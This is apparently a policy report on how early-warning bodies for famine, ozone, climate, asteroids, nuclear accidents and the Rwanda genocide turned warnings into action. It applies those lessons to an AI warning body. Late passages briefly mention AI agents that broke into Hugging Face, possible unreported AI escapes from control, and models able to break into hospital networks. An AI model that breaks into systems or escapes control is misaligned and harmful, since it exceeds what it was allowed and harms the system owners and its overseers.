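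The improvement did not last. After 2011, officials in Somalia set up a dashboard of indicators with agreed trigger levels. *From early warning to early action in Somalia* describes wide agreement that the tool was valuable, but difficulty holding anyone accountable for acting on it. When drought returned a few years later, Oxfam and Save the Children judged that the world was again doing too little, too late. Analysts projected a famine in parts of southern Somalia for late 2022. Conditions never met the official thresholds for famine, but researchers estimated that the drought killed about 43,000 people that year.

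The memory of a failure can also distort the next response. In 2012, embarrassment over the previous year's failure in Somalia changed donors' priorities more than the warnings did. Politicians and charities wanted to show they had learned from Somalia, and some spoke of possible famine in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. FEWS NET expected conditions there to get no worse than phase 3, while it rated parts of the Horn of Africa at phase 4. Bailey found that attention still moved to the Sahel, possibly at the expense of people in greater need.

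### Money that a forecast releases

Aid agencies have tried to prevent hesitation by deciding in advance how to respond to a warning. Under this approach, called anticipatory action, they agree with donors on a trigger level for an indicator, what each organisation will do when the indicator reaches it, and who will pay. Reaching the trigger then releases the money without another round of appeals.

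The UN tested acting on flood forecasts along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage trigger. Preparations would begin when forecasters put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood above 50 per cent, about ten days ahead. Payments would follow when they expected the river to reach 0.85 metres above the government's danger level in about five days.

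The first stage came on 4 July, and World Food Programme staff started telephoning poor households to check their details. The second came on 11 July. From 14 July the agency sent money to the phones of 23,434 households, more than half of them on the first day. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53, according to the Anticipation Hub), enough to buy food for two weeks. The river was due to peak on 17 July. After the severe flood of 2019, comparable payments had reached people 100 days after the peak.

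Pople and colleagues could measure the effect because the agency had time to sign up only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so households on its list without a working bKash account received nothing. Ten to twelve weeks later, the researchers surveyed by phone 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded. Children in the selected households were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 per cent higher life satisfaction. The selected households had also lost less property and were more likely to have moved people and animals to safety before the flood peaked.

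In a smaller survey five months after the flood, the selected households were 62 per cent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during it. Pople, Dercon and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, had estimated this effect at 36 per cent, so its size is uncertain, though both estimates are large.

The study was not a randomised trial. People with working accounts were slightly better educated, and they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as income. The payments probably helped, but because the study mainly compared early cash with no cash, it does not show how much better they were than the same money delivered after the flood. The payment itself may also have served as a warning, since only 60 per cent of the excluded households said anyone had warned them about the flood.

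The flood was unusually well suited to anticipatory action. River forecasts are accurate a few days ahead, and past floods show which water levels are dangerous. The payments cost only about $1.2 million, and if the flood had not come, the money would still have gone to very poor families. No AI indicator is as reliable as a river gauge, so an automatic response to an AI indicator should also cost little and be useful even after a false alarm. The 2009 vaccine contracts also released money at an agreed trigger, but they show how expensive this can be when the indicator does not measure the harm.

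### A network with one funder

These responses all depend on someone continuing to produce the forecasts. FEWS NET's one main funder was the US Agency for International Development, so when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, FEWS NET stopped work and took its website offline. It resumed operations later that year. The UN's food agencies and the IPC continued to monitor hunger during the shutdown, but they had relied on FEWS NET for some of their data and for an independent second opinion.

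A funder can also influence what a warning body publishes. In December 2024, FEWS NET warned of famine in northern Gaza. The American ambassador to Israel publicly objected that the analysts had used outdated population figures, and FEWS NET withdrew the warning after the US aid agency that funded it asked it to. The ambassador may have been right about the figures, but outsiders could not tell whether FEWS NET would have withdrawn the warning if another government had made the same complaint. An AI warning body would raise the same doubt if most of its budget came from the United States, where many of the companies it monitored would be based.

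## What became of warnings from scientific and technical bodies?

Two months after FEWS NET withdrew its famine warning for northern Gaza, a network of astronomers withdrew an asteroid warning, based on measurements that anyone could look up. Designers of an AI warning body can learn from this network and from three older arrangements that cover the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear accidents. The astronomers alerted governments within three days after a threshold was crossed, but binding climate targets came seven years after climate scientists' first report.

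### Ozone: science on the treaty's calendar

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. A few countries banned most CFC sprays. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which called for research and data exchange but required no cuts, according to IISD's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025), a record of a later ozone meeting.

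Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had recorded similar lows, but its software had flagged them as possible errors and scientists were still checking them. Farman's team had been measuring ozone at the same place since the 1950s.

Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) 28 months after Farman's paper. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries got a grace period. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the decisive aircraft measurements came out two weeks after the signing. But the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the protocol to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits, mostly cancer deaths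 avoided over many decades, at more than $3.5 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, acting was worthwhile if the scientists had even a 0.6 per cent chance of being right.

The negotiators also expected to need to change the limits. They agreed to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The reviews would use assessments by expert panels, which they formally set up in 1989, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Under its terms of reference from UNEP, the first scientific panel had to deliver its report ten months before the meeting that would use it, with a ten-page summary that policymakers could understand. After receiving that report, governments agreed in June 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. After the next assessment, they brought the date forward to 1996.

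Governments could move this fast because the protocol lets them tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide, and the new limit binds every party about six months later. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. Governments have also asked the panels to tell them about significant developments between reports, so the scientists do not have to wait for the next four-yearly report to share bad news. A separate panel reviews the available substitutes every year, according to *Assessment Panels*, so ministers also learn what they could do about the problem.

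The ozone treaty had advantages besides good procedure. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. American producers came to prefer a global rule to a national one that would have bound only them, and they expected to sell the substitutes. The Reagan administration pushed for deep cuts. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Sceptics can fairly say that governments acted on the science because the cuts it called for were affordable.

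The substitutes included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, one of which lasts 228 years in the atmosphere (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*). In 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs under the same treaty.

Anyone with the right instruments can also check compliance from outside, because the gases mix into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were declaring almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Outsiders can't check for secret AI training runs in the same way, because these leave no comparable trace.

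### Climate: what approval buys

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, works on a much larger problem and has a more elaborate procedure. Governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors, who review published research and revise their drafts in response to comments. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited about 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments. Delegates then approve the summary line by line. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't stop delegates from deleting text. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had led the work on a chapter about international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of its section in the summary. The chapter itself was kept, but few ministers read the chapters.

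In return, governments' buy-in makes it easier to write the IPCC's findings directly into national and international policy, according to Pouget and colleagues, although similar later bodies have not gained the same standing. Approving a report also doesn't commit governments to act on it. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" a report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after their delegates had joined in approving its summary.

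Evidence is mixed on whether the IPCC's process makes its findings too mild. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the panel has been over-optimistic for the sake of political compromise. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that sea level had been rising about 60 per cent faster than the IPCC's best estimates, while temperatures had closely followed its projections. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later examined 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007, including several from IPCC reports. Fourteen matched observed temperatures once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

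So the caution seems to be greatest where the science is least settled. The 2007 report left the possible acceleration of ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level range because scientists could not model it well. The scientists made that choice themselves, so a panel whose reports don't need government approval, such as the UN Panel on AI, could easily be just as cautious about loss of control.

The same 2007 report also made the famously exaggerated claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim appeared in a chapter that governments do not approve line by line. The IPCC withdrew it only in January 2010, after its chairman had dismissed a contrary Indian study as "voodoo science". The delay probably harmed the panel more than the error did.

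### Asteroids: a warning that was meant to change

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space institutions. It and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies discuss how to respond, grew out of a UN recommendation in 2013. Their rules appear in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), and require different levels of certainty for different actions:

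| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Above 1 per cent | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10 per cent | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | Above 1 per cent | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The two groups called the 1 per cent level a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late. Another reason they gave was that an occasional alert shows that the network works. They set the 20-metre limit after an object of about 18 metres exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and did more damage than expected.

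A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 27 January, three centres that calculate orbits separately, one American and two European, agreed that its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. The International Asteroid Warning Network had waited for all three to agree, according to IAWN (2025). It notified the UN's space office on 29 January, and the office informed member states the next day.

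IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gives the essentials on one page: the probability of impact (1.3 per cent), the date, the regions at risk, the asteroid's likely size (40 to 90 metres) and how far the blast could reach (up to 50 km). The astronomers expected to learn more until early April, when the asteroid would fade from view until 2028. They wrote that the probability might rise to a couple of tens of per cent but would more likely fall back below 1 per cent. A few days later, IAWN (2025) decided it would write again if the probability passed 10 per cent, dropped below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view.

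Better measurements can make the estimated chance of an asteroid impact rise before it falls to zero, which looks like indecision. Earth is about 12,700 km wide. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long that includes Earth, with every point equally likely. The chance of a hit is then about 1.3 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. If the next measurement shows that Earth is outside the line, the chance falls to zero.

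The real figure peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and was below 1 per cent within three days. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 per cent and ruled out any significant danger for a century. Nobody had to admit a mistake, because about 76 of every 77 warnings at 1.3 per cent should end without an impact, and IAWN had said at the start that there would probably be none.

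*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes the episode as generally a public-relations success. Most press coverage was factual, although one newspaper redrew the risk zone to include countries that had never been in it. NASA was assessing its own work, and press coverage is only a rough guide to whether the public will trust the next warning. The next warning may come soon, because two new telescopes should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now.

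The review is less reassuring about the response. The asteroid was probably large enough to meet the published conditions for planning a space mission, but SMPAG chose to wait for more observations because it judged that little time would be lost. Waiting turned out well, but when engineers studied what they could have done if the danger had grown, they found that a scouting mission would ideally have left in December 2025. The lead analyst said that nobody could currently prepare one that fast. The alarm might also have been avoided if the giant radar telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had not collapsed in 2020, as it would have had a reasonable chance of settling the matter before the probability of an impact reached 1 per cent.

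### Nuclear accidents: a duty to tell the neighbours

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident about 67 hours later, on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms at a Swedish power station had made it impossible to hide. People further west could have used that time to keep children indoors and cows off contaminated grass.

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It covers civilian reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport, among other things. A state must report an accident involving any of these if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected,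 directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply information that would help them limit the harm, such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather. Notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the state where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter to other countries. Serious accidents are rare, so it is hard to judge how well the convention works. When the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, Japan informed the agency the same day. Critics then complained that the agency passed on Japanese information with too little analysis. In September 2011, member states asked it to publish its own assessments and forecasts during emergencies.

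In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. No country reported an accident. A large group of scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it had nothing to report even if the scientists were right. Other countries learned of the release only because radiation, like CFCs, can be measured from abroad.

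### What an AI body could copy

| Case | Trigger | Addressee | Response available | From warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Discovery of the hole, then scheduled reviews | Treaty members | Cut a few chemicals | 28 months to a treaty |
| Climate | None; a report every five to seven years | Governments | Cut fossil-fuel use across the economy | 7 years from the first report to binding targets for rich countries |
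| Asteroids | 1 per cent chance of impact | UN member states and space agencies | Observe, then evacuate or deflect | 3 days from threshold to notice; mission planners waited |
| Nuclear accidents | A release that could matter abroad | Countries at risk and the nuclear agency | Shelter, iodine tablets, food controls | "Forthwith" |

An AI body could most easily borrow the astronomers' habits. It could write down the conditions under which it would issue a warning, raise the warning's level or withdraw it. If a model appeared able to break into hospital networks, the body could require AI security institutes in three countries to reproduce the result separately before it told governments. It could announce that it would retest the model against repaired software in six weeks and lift the warning if the attacks failed. Nobody would then need to see a withdrawal as backing down, because it would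 follow from a scheduled test.

An AI body could copy the graded thresholds used for asteroid warnings, with a low one for telling governments and a higher one for asking them to spend money. It could not use a figure like the 1 per cent chance of impact, which astronomers calculate from the laws of motion and can publish without making an impact more likely. It would have to use test results instead of a probability of catastrophe, and some developers would disagree about what the results meant.

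The ozone treaty offers a way to turn assessments into decisions. Its scientists report months before a meeting that already has the power to tighten the rules. The UN Panel's annual report does not go to a meeting with that power. Four years between reviews would be far too long for AI, but the arrangement would work as well with yearly reviews. A body could also keep running a few old tests that developers had lost interest in, leaving them unchanged as Farman did with his ozone measurements. The IPCC's line-by-line approval would suit only a slow background report.

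A notification duty would probably be the quickest to set up. Governments agreed on the nuclear notification duty within months because it required them only to report accidents and did not regulate their reactors. An AI version would need a more exact trigger than "significance", because other countries have no instrument that could detect an unreported AI escape. The definitions of control incidents and near misses that American agencies proposed in October 2026 would be a usable first draft of that trigger.

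## Why do governments heed some warnings and ignore others?

In January 2025, the astronomers' notice about an asteroid reached the UN's member states within a day. In January 1994, a general's warning of mass murder in Rwanda reached UN headquarters within hours, and officials replied the same evening, telling him to do nothing until they sent instructions. Slow delivery can't explain why his warning failed. Researchers look instead at how far recipients trust the information, how persuasively the sender presents it, and what recipients stand to gain or lose by acting. Rwanda is a good test of these explanations because the UN later opened its archives to an independent inquiry.

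### The cable from Kigali

Roméo Dallaire commanded the UN peacekeepers monitoring a truce between Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government and Tutsi-led rebels. In *Request for Protection of Informant*, Dallaire (1994) told headquarters about a trainer in the Interahamwe, a militia of the ruling party. The trainer said the militia had 1,700 men spread around the capital, Kigali, and that he had orders to register every Tutsi there. He suspected the purpose was extermination, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons in return for protection for his family. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours.

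Dallaire's early warning named the likely killers and victims, proposed a raid to recover weapons, and came almost three months before the killing began. Headquarters refused to allow the raid. The United Nations inquiry, published in December 1999, found that officials thought it would exceed the force's mandate. The Security Council had left the recovery of weapons out of that mandate. Officials told Dallaire to brief the Belgian, French and American ambassadors and to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose own party ran the militia. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The party's president reportedly had weapons handed out faster. On 6 April, attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and the killing began within hours. About 800,000 people died in some 100 days.

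The refusal is easier to understand given what officials knew in January. Dallaire himself had reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not rule out a trap. His force had no unit to evaluate intelligence, and the Belgian military analyst who assessed the claims thought a deserter was an unreliable source. Judges at the later war-crimes tribunal found some of the informant's claims false, and were not convinced that the militia had received its weapons and training for extermination rather than for renewed war with the rebels (National Security Archive, 2014). As late as 2 March, Dallaire told the ambassadors that he doubted recent killings in Kigali had an ethnic motive.

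It is also unclear whether the raid would have prevented the genocide. Most of the killers used machetes and other simple weapons, not the rifles that Dallaire wanted to seize. A show of force might still have deterred the organisers.

The response after April is stronger evidence that poor information was not the main problem. By May governments no longer needed a warning, and the Security Council had voted to raise the force to 5,500. According to the United Nations inquiry, officials then spent weeks asking governments for troops, with little success. A few African countries were willing to send soldiers if somebody else would equip and pay for them. Ingvar Carlsson, the former Swedish prime minister who led the inquiry, called the lack of resources and commitment the "overriding failure", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999).

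### Credible, relevant and legitimate

The best-known theory of why officials use some expert advice and ignore the rest comes from research on the environment. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that information must have three qualities in the eyes of its users:

- Credibility: it meets their standards of technical adequacy.
- Salience, or relevance: it bears on a choice they face, and comes at the right time.
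- Legitimacy: they think that the people who produced it worked fairly and considered their interests.

Users may disregard an assessment that falls short on just one of these. For example, the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large review in the 1990s, addressed questions that held little interest for the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. Developing countries questioned the early work of the IPCC because few of their scientists took part.

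Improving one quality often damages another. If ministers help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political influence. An AI warning body would face the same trade-off with developers. Their engineers know best which test results matter, but their involvement would make either a warning or a decision not to warn look compromised.

Cash and colleagues studied water management, crop research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Their subsequent journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies their ideas to eruptions. This evidence is broad, but the theory is hard to refute because it depends on whether users judge a warning to be salient, credible and legitimate. Anyone who studies a neglected warning afterwards can conclude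 that it must have lacked one of these qualities. A fair test would measure all three before users decide whether to act.

The theory explains part of what happened in Rwanda. Dallaire's cable was highly relevant, but its credibility was in doubt. By May the reports were no longer in serious doubt, yet governments still sent few troops. The three qualities may be necessary, but they give a government neither the means nor the wish to act.

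### Warnings as persuasion

In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) question whether good warnings are as common as people later believe. They compared how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They included warnings from diplomats, intelligence analysts, journalists and charities.

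*When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) describes a book-length study that treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between sender and recipient. Officials are more likely to believe a source they know and a message that fits what they already think, and more likely to act if the warning is specific and they can feasibly do something about it. Meyer says the study challenges accounts that mainly blame decision-makers for being unreceptive or lacking political will. Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failures who reviewed the book, concludes from it that warnings are rarely as clear or as numerous at the time as they seem in hindsight.

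This fits well with how the UN responded to Dallaire's warning in January 1994. American soldiers had died in a UN-backed intervention in Somalia the previous autumn, and officials in New York judged Dallaire's plan by that experience. They wrote that their overriding concern was to avoid a course that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". Dallaire was also new to Rwanda, and they did not know his informant. But all four conflicts in the study did break out, so the cases cannot show how many equally persuasive warnings were false, or whether officials who learned to trust such warnings would make better decisions overall.

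Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy put more of the blame on recipients in their book *Warnings* (2017). They describe seven experts who each foresaw a disaster but could not get anyone to act. One of them, the Japanese geologist Yukinobu Okamura, told a government panel in 2009 that the Fukushima nuclear plant's safety review should account for a huge tsunami that had hit the same coast in 869. From these cases they derive a checklist for spotting such people, which covers the warning, the decision-makers, the expert and the critics. They found that officials discount a disaster that has not happened in living memory, and that responsibility is often so widely shared that nobody feels obliged to respond.

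They then apply the checklist to people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But they based the checklist on experts who had turned out to be right. Without a comparison group of equally confident, well-qualified experts who were wrong, nobody can say how well it distinguishes between the two.

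### What voters reward

Politicians may believe a warning and still have little incentive to act on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured that incentive in the United States by combining the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 counties. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection, and compared each county with itself over time.

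Voters rewarded relief. Because the researchers used the logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. With their estimated coefficient of 0.454, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gains the president's party

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

of the county's vote. That works out at about $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on the vote, although it did far more good. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages, so the next dollar might achieve less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

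Voters did not reward even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. This gives little support to the idea that preparedness goes unrewarded because its benefits arrive under a later president. Voters seemed to respond to who received the money. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. The estimate for preparedness money that went directly to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward that as well. If they would, payments like those that Bangladeshi households received before the 2020 flood could be good policy and also win votes.

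Delaying the release of a dangerous AI model is the least popular kind of preparedness, because the benefit would be invisible and spread over everyone, while the developer and its customers would notice the delay immediately. President Clinton faced a similar calculation in early 1994. Voters would have blamed him for soldiers killed in Rwanda but would hardly have thanked him for preventing a genocide.

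### Governments that do not want to be the subject

Warnings about human conduct, unlike warnings about asteroids, may also be addressed to the people whose conduct is the danger. Rwanda sat on the Security Council in 1994, so whatever UN officials told the Council about the militia would also have reached the militia's patrons.

The United Nations inquiry found that headquarters had too few resources for early warning and risk analysis. In August 2000 a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi recommended a central unit to collect and analyse information about conflicts from across the organisation. Its staff would come largely from existing teams scattered among departments. Member states refused to approve the unit, even after Secretary-General Kofi Annan offered a smaller version. Many developing countries feared that the UN would gather intelligence on them and that powerful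 states would use the findings as a pretext to interfere.

Governments had reason to fear a standing UN analysis unit. A government listed as a likely site of conflict could lose investors and come under foreign pressure, even if the analysts were wrong. But the governments that most needed monitoring could also vote on whether to allow it. States later accepted analysis centres within individual peacekeeping missions, and in 2017 the UN adopted a policy on intelligence for peacekeeping. This suggests that they objected less to analysis than to a permanent unit in New York that could examine any of them. The same objection could arise over AI, because the countries with the most capable developers would be both the main recipients of warnings and their main subject.

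### Five conditions compared

These explanations suggest five conditions that should help a warning lead to action. First, the warning has a specific recipient. Second, people have agreed in advance what will trigger a response. Third, an affordable measure is available. Fourth, the money or legal powers to carry it out are already in place. Fifth, the recipient has a duty to reply. The table applies these conditions to eleven cases from finance, health, hunger, science and war. It omits Chernobyl and the IMF's record before 2008 because the main failure in both was that officials did not warn.

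| Case | Named addressee | Agreed trigger | Affordable measure | Money or powers in place | Duty to reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone reviews from 1990 | Yes | No, fixed dates | Yes | Yes | No | Governments tightened the limits repeatedly |
| First climate report, 1990 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Binding targets after seven years |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | Headquarters refused the raid |
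| Bank for International Settlements on credit, 2003–07 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Little before the crisis |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Governments bought vaccine, much of it unused |
| Somalia, 2011 | Unclear | Only famine itself | Partly | No | No | Much of the money came after the famine declaration |
| Somalia, 2017 | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No | Aid came earlier, and no famine occurred |
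| European housing, 2016–22 | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | For recommendations | Anything from binding limits to an explanation |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Yes | Not tied to a response | Yes | In rich countries | No | Most governments waited about six weeks |
| Bangladesh flood, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Payments came before the peak |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Notice in three days, then more observation |

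Responses were fastest where people had already agreed on a trigger and someone had the money or authority to act. In the Bangladeshi flood, the swine-flu purchases and the asteroid notice, nobody had to persuade others before acting. In the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, rich governments had the money and authority to buy protective equipment, but the WHO's declaration did not commit them to buying any. Swine flu shows that these conditions can speed up a response without ensuring that it is the right size.

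Somalia in 2017 is an exception to the pattern. Donors acted earlier than in 2011, even though they had neither an automatic trigger nor a reserve fund. The memory of the previous famine and easier access to hungry people probably made up for the lack of both.

The table contains almost no evidence about the effect of a duty to reply, because only the European case has one. Officials can also easily reply without acting. UN headquarters answered Dallaire twice in about a day, giving reasons, and refused both times. An act-or-explain rule would have forced officials to give those reasons to the whole Security Council, which might have helped, although Rwanda was then a Council member and would have heard them.

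Eleven cases cannot prove much, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and most of those combinations do not appear. The conditions also tend to occur together, since governments agree on triggers most readily when the response costs little. A trigger may therefore be a sign that governments were already willing to act, rather than the reason they acted. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each case ended, and may be tempted to call a measure "affordable" because a government took it.

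Successful warnings are also harder to find. The UN investigated its failure in Rwanda because hundreds of thousands of people had died. If Dallaire had seized the weapons and the militia had given up its plans, the episode might have received only a brief mention in a routine report, and some diplomats would have called him reckless. There is also no count of the cables UN headquarters received in those years that warned of massacres that never happened. Without counts of both successful warnings and false alarms, nobody can say what share of warnings governments heed or should heed.

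### Does it take a crisis?

Some analysts doubt that better warnings would change much. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The history of warning bodies offers plenty of support for this argument. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 crash, the duty to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, and the famine network FEWS NET after famines in Ethiopia and Sudan. The argument also fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward help for damage they can see.

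But a crisis does not always make governments act. They did not send enough troops to Rwanda even during the genocide. After COVID-19, states rejected a proposed early action alert for the uncertain first weeks of an outbreak. Governments also sometimes act before a disaster. They agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole and before anyone could count its victims, though the discovery of the hole was a shock.

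Crises also seem to affect when governments act more than what they do. The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments "policy windows", in which officials turn to a solution that somebody has already worked out. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded 15 months later, negotiators could build on those guidelines, and they finished the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in five months.

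An AI warning body could likewise be useful even if governments ignored its first warnings, because they could later use the procedures it had prepared. Suppose ministers dismissed a warning in March that a model could break into hospital networks, and attackers used it to do so in June. If the body had already drafted and rehearsed a procedure with developers for restricting access to the model, ministers could save weeks in responding, though this would not help the patients harmed in June. Such preparation would also be of little use against a danger whose first occurrence was a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, because most of the harm might be done before governments could act.

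## What have governments done with warnings about AI so far?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, causing a small crisis for frontier AI. Officials and scientists issued warnings about AI both before and after the break-in. By late November, governments had discussed AI in the Security Council and signed two declarations, and the United States had at one point forced a company to switch off two models.

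When a government decision follows a warning, the warning may not have caused it. Officials may have prepared the decision long before the warning came, or may have reacted to the same event that alarmed the people who issued it. A warning deserves more credit if officials cited it, did what it recommended and had not started doing so before it was issued.

### The yearly safety reports

The International AI Safety Report has the longest record of these warnings, and its influence is the hardest to trace. Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, five months before the report's interim version came out, so the report cannot have inspired the Act. The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, followed in July 2025 and covers some of the same risks as the report, including loss of control. But Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, also led one of the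 groups that wrote the code, which could explain the overlap even if no official read the report.

The report's clearest influence on law was probably in California. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI, and their June 2025 recommendations used the report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Legislators drew on the group's advice when they wrote SB 53. The report was one source among many, though, and nobody can say whether California would have passed a weaker law without it.

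The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out at a bad time for influencing Washington, on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump revoked an order that required developers to report their largest training runs. The report, led by Yoshua Bengio, was written for a summit in Paris that February, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

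According to the Élysée, the states and companies behind November's Paris Call said they were building on the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, this year's G7 meeting on AI, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They named neither the safety report nor the UN Panel. The omission is weak evidence, since lists in diplomatic texts mostly reflect which governments want a mention, but it is what one would expect of a report that informs officials without giving them anything particular to decide.

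### Mythos and the finance ministries

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company in effect issued a warning about its own product by giving early access to firms that run essential IT systems, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

Claims Journal reports that representatives of the Financial Stability Board discussed Mythos the same month, during the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank, and that the board began collecting information from its members. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the board's main committee for monitoring risks. He said there was no immediate attack or crisis, but that AI was speeding up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

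The board had done some preparation in October 2025, when it examined how financial authorities monitor AI and found that most were at an early stage, without shared definitions or comparable data. That work dealt mainly with banks' own use of AI and their dependence on a few suppliers. Mythos raised the separate problem that someone else's AI could harm a bank that used none. The board could share information among its members, but it could not give them access to the model, which few institutions outside the United States had.

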